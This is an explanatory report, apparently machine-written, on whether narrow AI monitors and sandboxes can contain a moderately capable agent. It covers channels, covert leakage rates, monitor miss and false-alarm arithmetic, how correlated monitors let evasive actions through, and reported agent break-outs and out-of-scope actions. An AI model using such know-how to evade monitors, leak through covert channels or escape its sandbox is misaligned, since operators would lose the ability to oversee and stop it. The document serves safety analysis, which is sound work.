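# Boxing an AI system: whether narrower AI monitors can contain a moderately capable agent

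## What it means to box an AI system

Boxing an AI system means running it in a closed computing environment and watching what goes in and out. The box consists of the environment, its rules and its monitors. Researchers also call this containment or confinement. The idea is older than modern AI. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson posed a "confinement problem" for ordinary programs. Boxing became a practical concern for AI once companies began to let AI systems write software, browse the web and run commands for long stretches without a person checking each step.

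A company gives a general AI system a job, such as repairing faults in a large body of code. The system works inside a sandbox, the software part of the box, which limits the files, programs and networks it can reach. One or more narrower AI monitors read the record of what it does, and sometimes also the text it writes while working towards an answer. When something looks wrong, a monitor blocks the step or raises an alarm, and a person on duty decides whether to stop the run. People argued for decades about whether this would work when the system inside is good enough to find a way out, but they had almost no data until 2026.

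### Agents, tools, monitors and channels

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions. A tool AI has a bounded task, such as classifying or predicting, and does not act on its own. Either can be highly skilled. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* lists systems that match or beat people at hard tasks without raising worries that they might go rogue. One of them, AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold and earned its creators a Nobel Prize, is clearly a tool. Newport's other examples, Tesla's self-driving software and a Meta program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, are closer to agents because they take actions. They still don't raise worries about going rogue because each acts only within a single activity.

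A monitor watches an agent's actions or reasoning and raises an alarm or blocks a step. It has a narrower task and more limited access than the agent, but it doesn't always use different technology. Many monitors run on large language models, as the agents do. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of the field, describes one design that pairs two language models, one to emulate and the other to judge safety. A monitor that runs on a language model may share weaknesses with the agent it watches or with another monitor, and shared weaknesses greatly affect the calculations below.

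The remaining term, channel, means any path, intended or not, by which information enters or leaves the box. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a well-kept sandbox as one with a restricted view of the files, limited network access and no passwords or keys unless someone has expressly granted them. The paper adds that the sandbox's protection is no longer complete once the agent can communicate through an unfiltered channel. Filtering every channel is demanding because the agent has to hand over its work, which is itself a channel.

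If operators closed every channel, the system would be very safe but useless. Each channel they open makes it more useful but adds some risk. *Agentic AI Security* reports that sandboxing can slow a system down. In groups of agents, limiting how they interact reduced the spread of malicious prompts between them but made them work together less efficiently. The survey also notes that researchers have found flaws in sandbox software itself.

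A useful definition of the box therefore includes more than isolation. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) defines a sandbox for testing AI as a controlled environment with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and collecting evidence, and asks testers to state what risk they assume remains. A sandbox with solid isolation but nobody able to intervene meets only part of that definition.

### How capable is "moderately capable"?

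A moderately capable agent is about as good as a skilled human at the tasks that matter for escape, and well short of superintelligence. This report considers only such agents because the answer would probably be different for much weaker or much stronger ones.

A much weaker agent stays inside mainly because it cannot use the holes that exist. The operators' chief worry is then their own carelessness, since even a weak agent can walk through an open door. A superintelligent agent poses a different problem. It might find holes that no engineer has imagined, predict what the monitor will flag, or talk its keepers into helping. Testing the box beforehand would also prove little, because the testers would be less able than the thing they were testing for. In the middle range, testing means something: skilled people can attack the box first, and what they fail to find is at least some evidence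 about what an agent of similar skill will fail to find. (Only some. A company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, and thousands of tries by a moderately skilled attacker are not the same as one.)

Real systems also aren't equally capable at every task. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that models can be very good at small tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, while lacking the judgment to tell whether an action serves a wider plan. Such a model might competently carry out a dangerous step in a scheme that never had a plausible chance of working. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from agents that calculate well. If that is right, we can't assume, as people sometimes do, that a moderately capable agent that is unable to win will realize this and not try. "Moderately capable" is best read task by task, with an agent's skill at escaping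 treated separately from its judgment about whether escaping is worthwhile.

### Four things that "escape" runs together

Strictly, an escape happens when an AI system gains access to anything outside the box that its operators did not allow. News reports use the word more broadly. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. In October 2026, Sourbut judged that the first two had already happened and that the last two remained hypothetical but perhaps close.

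Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do it every day. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from such attacks in the trillions of dollars a year but calls it largely manageable, because defenders find and repair flaws about as fast as attackers find them. Attackers sometimes breach even computers kept off any network, through ingenuity or with someone's help.

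Breaking out means getting past the limits of the agent's own environment. Breaking out and breaking in can each happen without the other. Scientific American described tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which no agent broke out of a sandbox, because the institute had deliberately switched internet access on. In 10 of 122 runs, agents still took a total of 19 actions outside the intended scope of the test, some of them aimed at real people. The institute found no evidence that anyone came to harm. A watcher who looked only for sandbox breaches would have flagged none of the 122 runs. In Sourbut's running example, agents under test at OpenAI did both, breaking out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

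An agent that has broken out usually still runs on its developer's computers, where the developer can switch it off. After a full escape, the developer could no longer do that. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* describes a close counterpart to full escape called self-exfiltration, in which the AI steals its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and runs them on a server elsewhere.

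The picture of a box fits insider infiltration worst, because the AI misuses access it already has instead of escaping. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) applies the methods of personnel security to AI systems, treating an insider as someone who betrays trust and misuses legitimate access. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) advise government agencies and their contractors to treat the models they deploy as possible insiders, since these may have access to classified information and secure networks. ("Misaligned" here means acting on aims, or in ways, that developers and users did not intend.) Redwood Research argues that an AI running inside the company's own datacentre with its controls disabled can be substantially worse than one that has escaped, since it may have far more computing power and can interfere with the company's work from within. Counting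 only escapes as failures of the box would therefore leave out what may be the worst of the four outcomes.

### What has to go wrong

A boxed agent can cause damage outside the box only if several conditions all hold. The box must have a hole, and the agent must try to use it and succeed. Either the monitor must fail to notice, or people must fail to act on its alarm in time. Finally, something within the agent's reach must be vulnerable to harm. Most disputes about boxing concern one of these conditions, though the people involved do not always say which.

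*“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) sorts the year's headlines about AI escapes by cause. In one group, an agent found and exploited a flaw. In another, people had mistakenly left a way out while telling the model that it had no internet access. In a third, the agent stayed inside, but trusted software on the outside ran what it had written. The remaining story concerned a controlled study in which researchers had set out bait. The cause affects how much ability an escape takes, because an agent needs skill to find a flaw but not to use an opening that people left by mistake.

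Whether the agent tries to cross a boundary depends on its aims, but those aims need not be hostile. It may cross one merely because it blocks the result the agent was told to produce. Taylor's point that an agent may try even when trying makes no sense also applies here.

Detection depends on what the monitor can see. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face first detected the intrusion mentioned above partly through a narrow monitor of this kind, a language model that sorts security signals. This was a success for AI monitoring, but the monitor belonged to the victim and was outside the box. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that methods for detecting loss of control have fallen behind the abilities of AI systems, and that nobody can contain what they cannot see.

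Even when a monitor detects a problem, people may respond too late, because an agent can take many more steps while a person reads the first alarm. A monitor that can block steps itself avoids this delay, but it also halts legitimate work when it mistakes it for harmful activity. Operators largely choose what lies outside the sandbox. They decide beforehand whether it sits next to worthless test files or the company's customer records, and they can do so without knowing anything about the agent's aims.

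The links multiply. If N is the number of runs, the expected number of harmful escapes is

N × t × s × (1 − d × r) × h

where t is the chance that the agent tries in a given run, s the chance that a try succeeds (which folds in whether there is a hole at all), d the chance that the monitor notices, r the chance that someone then acts in time, and h the chance that an escape nobody stops does harm. Any factor close to zero makes the whole product small. This is the strongest general reason to think boxes can work. But the chances in the formula need not be independent of one another, and much of the trouble starts there.

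### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. They show how the quantities behave, not how large they are in practice.

| Link | Invented figure | Over 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to leave | 1 run in 1,000 | 10 tries |
| The try succeeds | 1 try in 20 | 0.5 expected escapes |
| The monitor misses it | 10% | 0.05 unnoticed escapes |
| The monitor flags a harmless action | 0.1% of 2 million actions | 2,000 false alarms |

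The figure of 0.5 escapes per 10,000 runs is an average. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in the batch is about 39%. They may well not be independent, since they probably all use the same sandbox with the same holes. Suppose instead that the sandbox has a 5% chance of containing a hole that every escape attempt gets through, and is otherwise secure. The average is still 0.5, but there is a 95% chance that no agent escapes and a 5% chance that about ten do. Operators can then learn much less from a long record without escapes than they could if the runs were independent.

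The monitor catches 90% of tries, which reduces unnoticed escapes to 0.05 per 10,000 runs, or one in every 200,000. Its miss rate, the share of harmful acts it lets pass, is 10%. The figure of 0.05 assumes that successful tries are as easy to catch as failed ones. That is generous, because the skill that lets an agent escape could also help it evade a monitor. The figure also leaves out escapes that the monitor notices but people fail to stop. If people act in time on only 80% of the escapes the monitor notices, slow responses allow another 0.09, more than the monitor misses, and the total rises to 0.14.

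The monitor also flags some harmless actions. With 200 actions in each run, it checks 2 million actions, and a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces 2,000 false alarms. It also catches nine of the ten real attempts, so about one alarm in 220 is real. After dismissing two hundred false alarms, a guard may not take the next alarm seriously.

On a test set where half the actions are harmful, 99.9% of the same monitor's alarms would be true. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that the share of alarms that are true depends on how common real cases are, and that they are far more common in benchmarks than in use. The paper recommends starting instead from how much people can review. It cites Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who allowed expensive human review for only 2% of an agent's runs. In the invented example, if false alarms fall at random, about 18% of harmless runs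 contain at least one. To fit a 2% limit, the monitor would have to raise false alarms about a tenth as often. The usual way to achieve this is to raise its alarm threshold, which makes it miss more harmful actions.

Sometimes no usable threshold can bring a monitor's false alarm rate down to the target. Suppose a monitor scores each run from 1 to 10 and gives the top score to 3% of harmless runs. Flagging only the runs that score 10 still produces a 3% false alarm rate, and the only way to get down to 2% is to flag nothing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls this limit a saturation floor.

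The natural remedy is a second monitor. If each monitor misses 10% of tries and their errors are independent, both miss the same try only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and unnoticed escapes fall from 0.05 to 0.005. If they miss mostly the same tries, the pair still misses nearly 10%. In general, if each monitor misses a share m of tries and the correlation between their misses is ρ (0 for none, 1 for complete overlap), the pair misses m² + ρ × m × (1 − m). With m at 10%, a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, more than five times the figure for independent errors.

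If the two monitors' mistakes are independent, counting an alarm from either one also raises the number of false alarms from 2,000 to almost 4,000. Requiring both to agree cuts that number to about two, but the pair then misses 19% of attempts, nearly twice as many as one monitor alone.

It is hard to make monitors fail independently. Two monitors built on the same language model, trained on similar examples and reading the same record are likely to miss similar things. An agent that is trying to avoid notice makes this worse, because it may settle on actions that neither monitor flags. Operators cannot easily learn from experience how much their monitors' misses overlap, because joint misses are rare and trigger no alarm. If each monitor misses one attempt in ten, then ten real attempts per 10,000 runs would produce, on average, one joint miss if the overlap were complete and 0.1 if the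 monitors missed independently. To measure the overlap, operators have to stage attempts and count how many both monitors miss.

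## From confining programs to confining minds, 1973 to 2021

The worked example relied on the assumption that operators know every path out of the box and can put a monitor on each one. Computer scientists had reason to doubt this assumption long before any AI system was capable enough to need boxing.

### The customer, the service and the bill

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who wants to run someone else's program, which he called the service, on confidential data. A modern example is a tax program, which can't work out what you owe unless you show it your income. The service can harm the customer by doing the job badly, which leaves wrong answers as evidence, or by leaking the data to the program's owner, which generally leaves no sign.

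Lampson asked how to run any program, even a hostile one, without letting it leak information. He didn't require every program to keep working when confined. Some would fail because they needed something the rules forbade, and a misbehaving one might get trapped while trying to escape. This concession is important for a proof that appeared in 2021.

Lampson's six examples of leaks use three categories of channel. The first is storage, such as a file that the service writes and its owner later reads. The second is legitimate channels, which the service needs to do business. His example is the bill. The owner must get a copy, so the service can hide a little of the customer's data in the amount. The third is covert channels, his term for paths that nobody meant to carry information. For instance, a program can leak data by changing how fast the computer runs, which another program running at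 the same time can detect.

Shrinking a covert channel doesn't close it. Lampson pointed out that if the service has any effect on the machine's performance, however slight, a suitable code will get a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly. A hypothetical channel carrying one bit per second would leak 86,400 bits a day, or roughly 1,800 words of English. It would leak a 256-bit encryption key in under five minutes, but a terabyte of data would take about 250,000 years. Limiting the rate therefore protects very large secrets, such as the weights of a big AI model, but does almost nothing to protect a password.

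The simplest rule that would prevent all this is Lampson's total isolation, which forbids a confined program to call any other program. He called it impractical because even ordinary input and output involve the operating system. He proposed instead that a confined program may call others if they are confined too, or if the customer trusts them. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it, and it must block every channel to deserve that trust. Lampson thought the number of channels "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", but he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity, and his own list contained only those he had been able to think of.

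Butler Lampson was still fairly hopeful in 1973. He thought the customer could decide in advance what the service may put into each channel, much as a purchase order fixes a bill, and the operating system could enforce this by slowing the program down or adding meaningless activity. A customer who found that too inefficient could accept a limited leak. In 1975, the computer scientist Steven Lipner judged that engineers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones would slow systems down unreasonably. Covert channels are hard to close because programs share machines to save money, and sharing lets one program detect another's activity.

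A covert channel needs a listener who knows the code. For Lampson's service, that listener is its owner. A boxed AI starts without one, which helps its operators, although other copies of it on the same hardware might fill the role. But while the service can only leak information, an AI can also cause harm through what people do with its answers. Those answers pass through the legitimate channel, which has to stay open.

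### A prisoner with more time than its guards

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was among the first to ask whether people could confine a mind, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them, physically or by rules, and examining their results. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoners' own time, they could come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set them free.

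If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than its masters, ten years of its thinking take a little over five minutes of their time. Vinge called this a weak form of superhumanity, in which the prisoner need only be faster than its masters. His argument loses force as the ratio falls, and present-day agents work faster than people but nowhere near a million times faster. Operators run thousands of copies, but a thousand agents that each work for an hour don't equal one that has studied its keepers for a thousand hours, unless they can share what they learn. The ratio also depends on how fast the guards think, which is part of the appeal of later proposals to use specialised AI systems as guards.

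The analogy also works only if the masters act on advice whose consequences they don't understand. People often do this, but they can refuse, or insist on advice they can check. Vinge offered no evidence about how often they would do either.

He also objected to the other half of Drexler's plan, building rules into the machine's mind. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, which competition would then favour. The same reasoning applies to a box. A company that confines its agents tightly may lose business to one that doesn't, however well the box works.

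### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist on the risks of advanced AI, tried to get evidence about human guards. People kept telling him that nothing a boxed AI could type would make them release it. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat with one of them as gatekeeper, and to pay the gatekeeper a small sum if they had not released him by the end.

Yudkowsky's published rules for the game require the two players to talk for an agreed minimum time, which was at least two hours in the early games. A single gatekeeper decides whether to release the AI. The person playing the AI may lie and use any argument, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words doesn't count, nor does getting them to accept a gift within the story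 that a real AI could obviously use to escape. The gatekeeper may resist in any way, even by refusing to be convinced or dropping out of character, but must keep reading and replying. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything but the result unless both agree.

Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules down only after the first two games, for which the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two hours. He has said that he followed the AI's side of the rules in both games. Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean in July, with $20. Both let him out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped, saying that he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. Other people took up the game, and one reported three wins and three losses by the end of 2013.

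Yudkowsky won three of five games, so some people who expected to hold out against a human being did not. This refutes the claim that no gatekeeper would ever give in, but five games are too few to estimate how often gatekeepers do. Even if the games had been independent trials with randomly chosen gatekeepers, a 95% confidence interval for the AI player's chance of winning would run from about 15% to about 95%. The games met neither condition. Yudkowsky's stated policy at first was to play only against people who seriously proposed boxing a superhuman AI and could not imagine being persuaded, and the later opponents were mostly curious.

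Yudkowsky argued for secrecy because people who read the transcript would say they'd never have fallen for that, and so learn nothing about what they might fall for. But the secrecy also means nobody else can tell why the gatekeepers gave in. The arguments might work on a professional guard with a real AI, or they might have worked only because it was a game, in which letting the AI out costs $10 and harms nobody. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later wrote that he had gone in indifferent to the money and curious about the method, and that he doubted the AI player could beat anyone with a real motive outside the game. The results fit his view, but two losses are weak evidence for it. A real guard would have far more to lose by releasing a dangerous AI, and might also have far more to gain if the AI could do what it promised.

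Yudkowsky meant the game to show that if a person can persuade a gatekeeper to let them out, a superhuman AI surely can. The game arguably bears more directly on a moderately capable agent, which would be about as persuasive as a gifted and determined human player, although an agent that writes excellent code may be much less persuasive than that. The rules make release harder than it would be in practice by forbidding trickery, which a real agent could use, and easier by denying the gatekeeper colleagues. Yudkowsky suggested a committee of gatekeepers as a variant for others to try. He called his own results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

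### Impossible, or at least pointless

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave the general argument behind these worries. He wrote that the ideal box would be a simulated world from which nothing could leak out, where people could watch an AI and decide whether it was safe to release. He called this the leakproof singularity and thought a moment's reflection showed it to be impossible, or at least pointless. An AI system must affect us in some way to be useful or interesting. At a minimum we have to observe it, and observing it lets information out of the box.

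He then argued that a leakproof box would also have to keep information about us from getting in. People decide whether to release the system, and a superintelligence that could talk to us, or had merely read enough human writing to model our psychology, could work out what would make us release it.

The claim of impossibility is strictly true, as Lampson would have recognised, because any observation of a system is a channel through which information can leak. But information can leak without the AI escaping, and operators can limit how much gets through. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who took up the problem in 2012, proposed allowing the AI only a few multiple-choice answers. Ten questions with four options each allow about a million combinations of answers, or 20 bits of information, and people write all the options beforehand. A superintelligence could hardly use 20 bits to talk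 someone into anything, though it might still do harm by choosing a wrong answer that people act on.

Whether a sealed box is pointless depends on what people want from it, and a nearly sealed one may be very useful. A reliable yes-or-no answer to the right question in medicine or engineering could be very valuable. A mathematical proof is longer, but a simple program can check it, so nobody needs to find it persuasive. Chalmers's argument has much more force for an agent that repairs software, because such an agent produces thousands of lines of code that people intend to run outside the box and may not read closely.

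His advice about keeping information out can now be followed only in part. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so the models contain a great deal of information about people before anyone puts them in a box. Operators can still withhold facts about the particular box and its guards.

Yampolskiy thought that an AI should never leave confinement, even if people had reason to believe it benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed. He replied that somebody would probably build an unconfined system sooner or later, and that it would presumably be better if the first one were benign. The papers of this period mostly discuss whether a box could hold an AI, rather than what happens when someone else builds one without a box.

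### Containment becomes an engineering subject

One response was to confine a different kind of AI. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. An oracle is better suited to confinement than an agent because it can work without access to files or networks. According to the *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, they examined physical security, the chance that the oracle would manipulate its questioners, and which questions are safe to ask. They also considered designing the system to be indifferent to certain events, so that it has no reason to cause or prevent them. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Chalmers's second step explains much of the remaining danger, since an AI can influence people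 just by answering questions.

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy turned from what the AI may say to the software around it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system about as able as a person at most mental tasks.) They thought earlier proposals for confining a superintelligence were too burdensome for any competitive project to adopt, and asked whether a less burdensome approach could still reduce the risk. They considered an experimental system as capable as one of the smartest humans, which is a little above the moderate range but much closer to it than Vinge's prisoner.

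Their example is a system whose only aim is a high score in a video game. It exploits flaws in the game, as human players have done. Its aim gives it no reason to stop there, so if flaws in the surrounding software allow an even higher score, it exploits them as well. It could end up loose on a server while aiming only for points. Babcock and colleagues also thought the usual remedy, testing, was circular. Developers would learn about such a system's abilities and aims mainly by testing it, but they can't be sure the test is safe until they know those abilities and aims.

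"The AGI Containment Problem" sets out six requirements for a container. It should block unintended channels and keep the AI from altering the logs that its developers read. It should have tripwires, automatic checks that halt the AI if it strays, which the AI cannot remove or examine in detail. Developers should also be able to repeat any run exactly, restore the hardware to a clean state after a test, and stop separate experiments from communicating. Half of these requirements help developers trust what they observe. Disconnecting a computer from every network, the most obvious measure, removes many channels but does not protect the test data or the hardware. In 2016 no available software met all six requirements.

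The paper sorts containment measures by how much they burden developers. A light measure, such as an off switch within easy reach, takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. A medium measure noticeably reduces performance or makes development harder. A heavy one severely limits what the AI can do or how people can work on it, as Yampolskiy's multiple-choice answers would. Babcock and colleagues thought that AI research at the time needed only light containment and that researchers were unlikely to adopt more. Light containment would probably be too little for a system that had shown it could improve itself. Developers therefore have to judge a system's abilities before choosing the box in which they will test them. Babcock and colleagues wanted the container to hold even if the system turned out to be significantly more intelligent than expected.

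They recommended layering defenses, because any single component may have a flaw. The AI can attack an outer layer only after breaking an inner one, and detectors in the outer layers, where the AI has more trouble finding them, alert the developers before it gets through the rest. They thought layering existing tools this way could go "a considerable way" towards solving the problem in practice. They also proposed putting a security researcher in the AI's position to see what that person could do.

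A year later, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) divided containment into seven subproblems in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. The first was what the AI might be able and inclined to do, and the second was the trade-off between security and usability. Three others were the choice of mechanisms, the design of tripwires, and graceful degradation, meaning that the container should weaken gradually instead of collapsing when a part fails. The remaining two were how to handle information that could help the AI manipulate somebody and how to prepare the people who work near it. For graceful degradation, they called for many dissimilar mechanisms, which partly addresses the problem of shared weaknesses.

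The guidelines report that every major sandboxing product the authors examined had had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years, and that the rate of discovery suggested many more to come. The authors thought it was probably feasible to find and fix all the flaws that are easy enough for a human to find, but they saw no reason to believe that any of these products would ever withstand an intelligence greater than ours. The first judgment is the relevant one for a moderately capable agent. It is encouraging, though it describes what defenders could do with enough effort and not what they had done.

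They also worried that if the box is too awkward to use, a researcher with a deadline will disable some critical part to get around a limitation. A medium container that people leave switched on may therefore protect better than a heavy one that they keep opening.

### The proof that no checker is perfect

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. A perfect containment procedure would have to make that decision in order to run harmless programs and stop harmful ones, so no such procedure exists.

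The proof rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can always tell whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops. If such a procedure existed, someone could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if the program would stop, and stops if it wouldn't. Given its own text, D would stop exactly when it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction.

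To get from halting to harm, suppose instead that there is a procedure, Harm, which always says correctly whether running a program will hurt people. Take any program T and input x, and build a new program P that does the following:

1. Run T on x, sealed off so that this step affects nothing outside.
2. If T stops, do something harmful.

P harms people if T stops on x, and otherwise never reaches its second line. Running Harm on P therefore reveals whether T stops on x. Since this works for every T and x, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can do that, so Harm can't exist.

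The argument doesn't depend on intelligence and holds even if P is a short, simple program. In the 1980s Fred Cohen proved a very similar result, that no program can detect all computer viruses without error. People still use virus scanners, which catch many viruses and miss some.

The proof rules out a checker that gives a correct yes or no about every program. A checker that may refuse to decide is still possible. It could approve only simple programs that it can fully analyse and reject the rest. It would fail to work out whether T stops, so it would refuse to run P, and the only loss would be whatever P was good for. Such a checker never approves a harmful program, though it rejects a great many harmless ones. Lampson had allowed for this in 1973 when he declined to promise that every program would still work in confinement. The theorem implies that a checker which must always decide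 must make at least one miss or false alarm across all programs. It doesn't establish how many errors a good checker must make on the programs that people actually run.

Time limits weaken the result further. If operators end every run after a day, they only need to know whether T stops within a day, and they can find out by running it in isolation for that long. A box also doesn't need to predict what a program would do. A sandbox with no network connection, for example, blocks both harmless and harmful messages.

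Engineers can prove things about particular programs, although no method works for all programs. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, but grants that they can verify a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses line by line and call it safe in every sense. Nobody can do this for a large neural network, but engineers may be able to do it for small, critical parts of the box around one. Even so, a proof covers only what the people who wrote it thought to describe. One researcher recalled having just proved that the core of an operating system satisfied a standard model of secrecy, and being profoundly disturbed to find that it still leaked information.

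The remaining practical difficulty is defining harm, which has little to do with undecidability. The theorem assumes that "harm" has an exact definition for Harm to compute. But whether a page of advice or a change to a company's software does harm depends on who uses it and how, and limiting the program's running time doesn't resolve that.

### Was there a consensus that confinement fails?

Yampolskiy writes that it is "generally agreed" that capability control, his term for restricted environments, off switches and tripwires, offers "at best temporary safety measures". In the same sentence, he says that these methods are not a long-term solution for controlling artificial *superintelligence*. People who quote only the first half make the claim seem to apply to boxing in general.

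The only reference he gives as evidence of agreement is Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is also his source for dividing control methods into those that limit what an AI can do and those that shape what it wants. The book is about superintelligent AI, not moderately capable agents. The 2017 guidelines, which Yampolskiy co-wrote, name three people who thought controlling AGI impossible or infeasible: Vinge, Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's remark that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control" would cover a moderately capable agent if it were true, but the guidelines quote it without any argument. Vinge was writing about a mind a million times faster than ours. In the dialogue Yudkowsky uses to introduce his experiments, the sceptic concedes that a box might work for "dumber-than-human AI".

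Chalmers similarly conceded that boxing had better prospects with early systems, including some a little more able than people, though he thought a superintelligence would almost certainly escape if it wanted to. He considered it not unreasonable to expect an initial period in which we could observe these early systems without giving them control over our world. During an online discussion of the AI-box games, one participant reported that almost everyone he had asked at the Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the two main centres of worry about superintelligence, supported boxing of some kind. This report is hearsay, as is most evidence about what a small field generally agreed on.

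So the sources support a narrower claim, that a box won't hold a superintelligence indefinitely. The sceptics thought a box might be enough for weak systems and hopeless for superhuman ones, which leaves open whether it could hold a system near human level. Babcock and colleagues came closest to studying such systems, and they were cautiously optimistic about containing them.

Yampolskiy analyses only what he takes to be the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases for future work. He reasons that whoever solves the hardest case can handle the simpler ones. This is sound, but a proof that nobody can control the hardest case would not show whether the easier ones can be controlled. A better reason he gives is that as technology advances, people will eventually have to face the hardest case anyway. On that view, a box that holds a moderately capable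 agent is useful only as long as agents stay moderately capable. He adds that people may get several attempts at the easier problems but only one at the hardest, and suggests using the easier ones to build up a stock of safety mechanisms.

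## Proposals to guard a general agent with specialised AI, 2012 to 2024

The idea of the narrow AI monitor came out of a 2012 argument about whether anyone needed to build a general agent.

### A tool, an agent and a chain of monitors

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. A reader reposted one part for separate discussion as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. In that part, Karnofsky complained that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between tool AI and agent AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which planned routes far better than he could. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can use or ignore.

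Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 study of oracles, set out Karnofsky's definitions of tools and agents in *Tools versus agents*. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a data set. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including what the action would probably lead to and which other actions score well, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, so even a system of general intelligence could stop after reporting and wouldn't need a box, because it would have no aims to pursue outside it.

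Karnofsky had tried the idea out a year earlier on Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. He described a tool that runs a short loop: it predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and reports the best action. Tallinn replied that the prediction step was a suspiciously convenient place to hide the details. Predicting what any action will do, in any field, is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. In the same exchange, Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) discussed tripwires, which Tallinn wanted to hide from the AI they would shut down. A tripwire is in effect a narrow guard, and this discussion came five years before Babcock and colleagues included tripwires in their list of requirements. Tallinn admitted that nobody could judge the value of tripwires so long before the systems they were meant for existed, and Karnofsky answered that this was his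 objection to them.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky called tools of this kind "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", a type of system people already worried about. Armstrong worried that a person choosing among a tool's plans would depend on the tool's own summary of where they lead. If someone asked a tool how to prevent human suffering and its list included killing everyone and curing every disease, the choice would be easy. But a real plan would more likely be a long series of harmless-looking steps, such as funding one laboratory and writing to one politician.

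One reader of Armstrong's post on LessWrong thought he was assuming too much secrecy. The reader said that many AI systems of the time stored what they knew in a form people could read, and suggested that developers could record and monitor even a brain-like system's inner monologue. If the strongest system thought too fast or too intricately for people to follow, developers could add a chain of weaker AIs, with people monitoring the first, the first monitoring the second, and so on up to the strongest. Another commenter objected that, apart from a few simple methods, everything then in use was harder to read than the spam filters under discussion.

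When two monitors watch the same agent side by side, either can raise the alarm, but in a chain, a warning that starts at the top has to get through every link to reach a person. If a chain has five links and each independently passes on a true warning 95% of the time, the warning reaches a person 77% of the time. Adding links narrows the gap in ability that each one has to bridge, which should make each more reliable, but ten links would do better than five only if each passed on more than about 97.5% of true warnings. The reader also described the monitors as lesser AGIs, weaker than the system at the top but just as general, so relying on them raised the same question about trust that they were supposed to settle.

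### General ability without a general agent

Vinge had directed his 1993 argument against confinement at Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) made a new proposal that relies much less on confinement. He observed that researchers mostly build AI systems for particular tasks, and that building such systems is itself a set of tasks, which AI can gradually take over. The result would be a large collection of what he called services, including the service of developing new ones. Together they could do anything a general agent could do, without any single service needing to be an agent with plans for the world.

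Nick Bostrom had argued that a wide range of goals give an intelligent agent reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with almost anything it might want later. Drexler answered that this holds for goals about the future, whereas a translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence in front of it, however much intelligence that takes. Seizing more computers would waste effort, and developers can train systems in ways that penalise waste. On this account, a service would not try to escape because escaping would not help with its task.

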